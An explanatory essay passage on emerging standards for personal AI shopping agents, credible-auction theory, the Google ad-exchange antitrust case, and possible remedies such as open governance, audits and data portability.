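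The newest standard is the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced it with Meta on October 6, and the partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Poppy governs how an agent finds a company, signs in for a customer and gets permission to act. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the customer signs in, and require the customer's approval for a booking.

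According to its site, the Personal Agent Protocol lets companies control which agents they admit and what those agents can do. Agents can also converse with a company's own agent in text and structured data, so they could haggle if the company allowed it. Poppy does not define what counts as a binding offer in such a conversation. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software with an extension that comes close to doing so. The company proposes an action, and the customer approves that exact version of it. This prevents the company from changing the terms after approval, but only the company makes proposals.

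Poppy spread quickly. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that version 1.0 came out in mid-November, with more than 100 design partners. Every Shopify store was to publish a Poppy file automatically, and Meta's assistant Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But the three Shopify stores PyTorchKR checked on November 17 all had files for version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. Payments tied to a customer's approval were only planned.

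Other standards cover narrower tasks. A2A carries messages between agents. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to record what a customer has authorized, and UCP can use it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check an agent's identity (poppy.md, *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, 2026).

| Standard | Main authors | Who runs it | Can a buyer make a counter-offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
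| A2A | Google | The Linux Foundation, since 2025 | Only in text or data whose meaning the agents agree on themselves |
| AP2 | Google, with payment companies | Google, at launch | No, it authorizes payments |
| ACP | Stripe and OpenAI, with Meta in some accounts | The founding maintainers | No, checkout at the seller's price |
| UCP | Google, Shopify and other companies | A technology council and a governance council | Not among its listed features, but a shop could add an extension |
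| Poppy | Sierra and Meta, with partners | Sierra and Meta lead it | Only in conversation, if the company allows it |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa | No, it identifies agents |

OpenProposal, the draft standard for advertising, goes further than these by marking some fields as open to a buyer's request.

Buyers aren't necessarily worse off without counter-offers. If an agent can compare the listed prices of 300 shops, competition may save its principal more than haggling with one of them would. In the commentary *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026), a business adviser, warns companies that such quick comparison would weaken brands and profit margins.

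But Neely also expects companies to profit from services around an open standard rather than from the standard itself. The gains would go to companies that help agents find shops, set the default permissions or see sessions across many businesses. Most customers accept recommended settings, so whoever writes the defaults largely decides what agents can do. A company that sees sessions at many shops could also learn enough about demand to help sellers charge different buyers different prices. Neely offers no data for these predictions, but search engines and online retailers already charge for ranking, and Rothschild and colleagues expect paid ranking to continue wherever a few intermediaries control discovery.

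### An auctioneer that breaks its own rules

Fair rules don't protect bidders if the operator can break them unnoticed. Suppose a platform runs a sealed second-price auction. One agent bids $100 and the other bids $72, so the winner should pay $72. The platform tells the winner that the second bid was $99. The winner can't disprove this, because a rival could have bid $99. If the platform keeps 10% of the price, it earns an extra $2.70 by lying.

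Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit from cheating that no bidder would detect. Cheating goes undetected when everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rivals. Akbarpour and Li assume the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, as most online platforms do.

Their trilemma concerns auctions that maximize the seller's average revenue. Such an auction can have at most two of three properties. It can take a single sealed message from each bidder, it can be strategy-proof, and it can be credible:

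| Auction, with the best minimum price | One sealed message | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rising clock | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, which the platform can't misreport to it. The clock auction is credible because bluffing is risky. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and each buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The rival leaves at $72. The platform could pretend that the rival is still bidding and let the price rise to $80, but it doesn't know the remaining bidder's limit:

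```
stop at $72:        $72 for certain
bluff up to $80:    $80 × (100 − 80)/(100 − 72) = $57.14 on average
```

A platform that wants sealed bids therefore has to give up either strategy-proofness or credibility. A clock auction keeps both, and although it takes people time, it takes software very little, since rising from $50 to $72 in $1 steps requires only 22 price changes. Of the three properties in the trilemma, the single sealed message seems the easiest for agents to give up, at least when one item is for sale.

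Cryptography offers another solution. Ferreira and Weinberg showed in 2020 that two rounds can be enough for a broad class of value distributions. Bidders first publish commitments to their bids and put down deposits, then reveal the bids. The deposits fix a weakness in the hashed bids described earlier, because an auctioneer that planted fake bids would lose the deposit on each one it didn't reveal.

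Publishing every bid would also expose a misreported price, but it would give bidders the information they need to signal to each other or punish a rival, as the companies did in the US spectrum auctions.

### Google's advertising exchange

Online advertising shows what can happen when one company writes the auction rules and also trades under them. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction can sell the ad space before the page finishes loading. Google ran the leading ad server, which publishers use to choose the winning bid. It also ran AdX, the largest exchange, and a tool that many advertisers use to bid. In 2016, a Google executive compared this to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

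In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets, one for publishers' ad servers and one for ad exchanges. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server to its exchange, AdX, since publishers needed the server to get full access to AdX's bids. AdX had charged about 20% of each sale for years. The government failed to prove its claim about a third market, for advertisers' tools, and Brinkema did not find that Google's purchases of the advertising companies DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive in themselves.

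Several of the practices in the case were rules about who could see or do what:

- **First Look** let AdX buy ad space before rival exchanges could compete for it in real time.
- **Last Look** let AdX see the best rival bid before deciding on its own.
- **Unified Pricing Rules**, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

Suppose the camera's seller uses a selling tool owned by one exchange. The best bid from elsewhere is $75. The exchange has a buyer that would pay up to $90, but because the exchange sees the $75 bid, it can win with $75.01. The seller loses whatever more that buyer would have bid without knowing the competing bid. The seller might respond by demanding at least $85 from this exchange while accepting less from others, but a unified pricing rule would prevent that.

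The publishers knew at least part of these rules. A lawsuit led by Texas alleged something closer to the cheating that Akbarpour and Li describe. According to the states, publishers believed that the second-highest bid set the winning advertiser's payment. Under a secret program called Bernanke, Google allegedly sometimes charged the advertiser the second-highest bid, paid the publisher only the third-highest, and used the difference to raise other bids made through its own tool. These are allegations, not findings of the Virginia court, but a publisher would have had trouble detecting such a program from its own payments.

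The Justice Department asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code its ad server uses to choose the winner. Google proposed instead to share AdX's bids with rival ad servers, drop the unified pricing rules for web display ads and accept a monitor. At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema was concerned that a sale could take a long time, especially with appeals, while changes in conduct could start sooner.

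The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for related conduct. It found that Google's ad server had given AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance. Google had stopped using Last Look in 2019, so publishers and rival exchanges waited about six years for these decisions. Agent marketplaces may change faster than that, so a remedy that depends on a long trial could arrive after the market has settled.

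### What authorities and standards bodies have done

Competition authorities have started with the question of which AI assistants can reach customers, rather than the rules for bargaining once they do. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case.

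Standards bodies have concentrated on security and compatibility. The Linux Foundation took over A2A in 2025 and that December set up a foundation for agent standards that also hosts the Model Context Protocol. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an agent standards initiative covering security, identity and interoperability. This work should make it easier for agents from different companies to deal with each other, but it doesn't address how many offers a seller can make or who sees the losing bids.

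### Four remedies

Open governance would give buyers and smaller sellers a say in the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, adoption is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. Publishing a specification under an open license, as Poppy and ACP do, meets only some of these conditions. Neely suggests that businesses also ask whether an uncertified agent can still reach them and who can change the default terms without notice.

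An independent foundation can help with the text of a standard, but it has less influence over the companies that use the standard. A platform could follow UCP exactly and still rank its own products first.

An auditor with access to the original signed bids could check the operator of a sealed-bid auction by recalculating the price. Suppose the auditor checks 1% of auctions at random, and misreporting the second-highest bid earns the platform $2.70. A penalty above $270 per detected lie would make lying unprofitable on average. Recalculating the price would not catch a platform that submits a fake bid through an account that looks genuine, so the auditor would also need to verify the bidders' identities.

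Portability reduces what a platform can charge its existing users. If the camera's seller would earn $6 less on another platform because its good reviews stay behind, its current platform can raise its fee by almost $6 before the seller leaves. Letting sellers take signed records of completed sales with them would reduce that loss. Buyers also need to be able to take their order histories and the preferences they have taught their agents. Those records would contain information about what a buyer is willing to pay, so the buyer should decide which parts a new platform or seller can see.

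A choice of protocol would let principals avoid rules that treat them badly. Some large companies already back several protocols. Dina notes that Stripe and Shopify had joined Visa's protocol before they became partners in Poppy, and both also helped develop UCP. A smaller shop that supports several standards has more software to maintain, and even one standard can split into mismatched versions, as Poppy did between 0.4 and 1.0.

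The buyer's agent also needs a seller that supports the protocol it chooses. If every camera shop supports only checkout at a listed price, an agent that knows three ways to haggle can only pay that price or try another shop.
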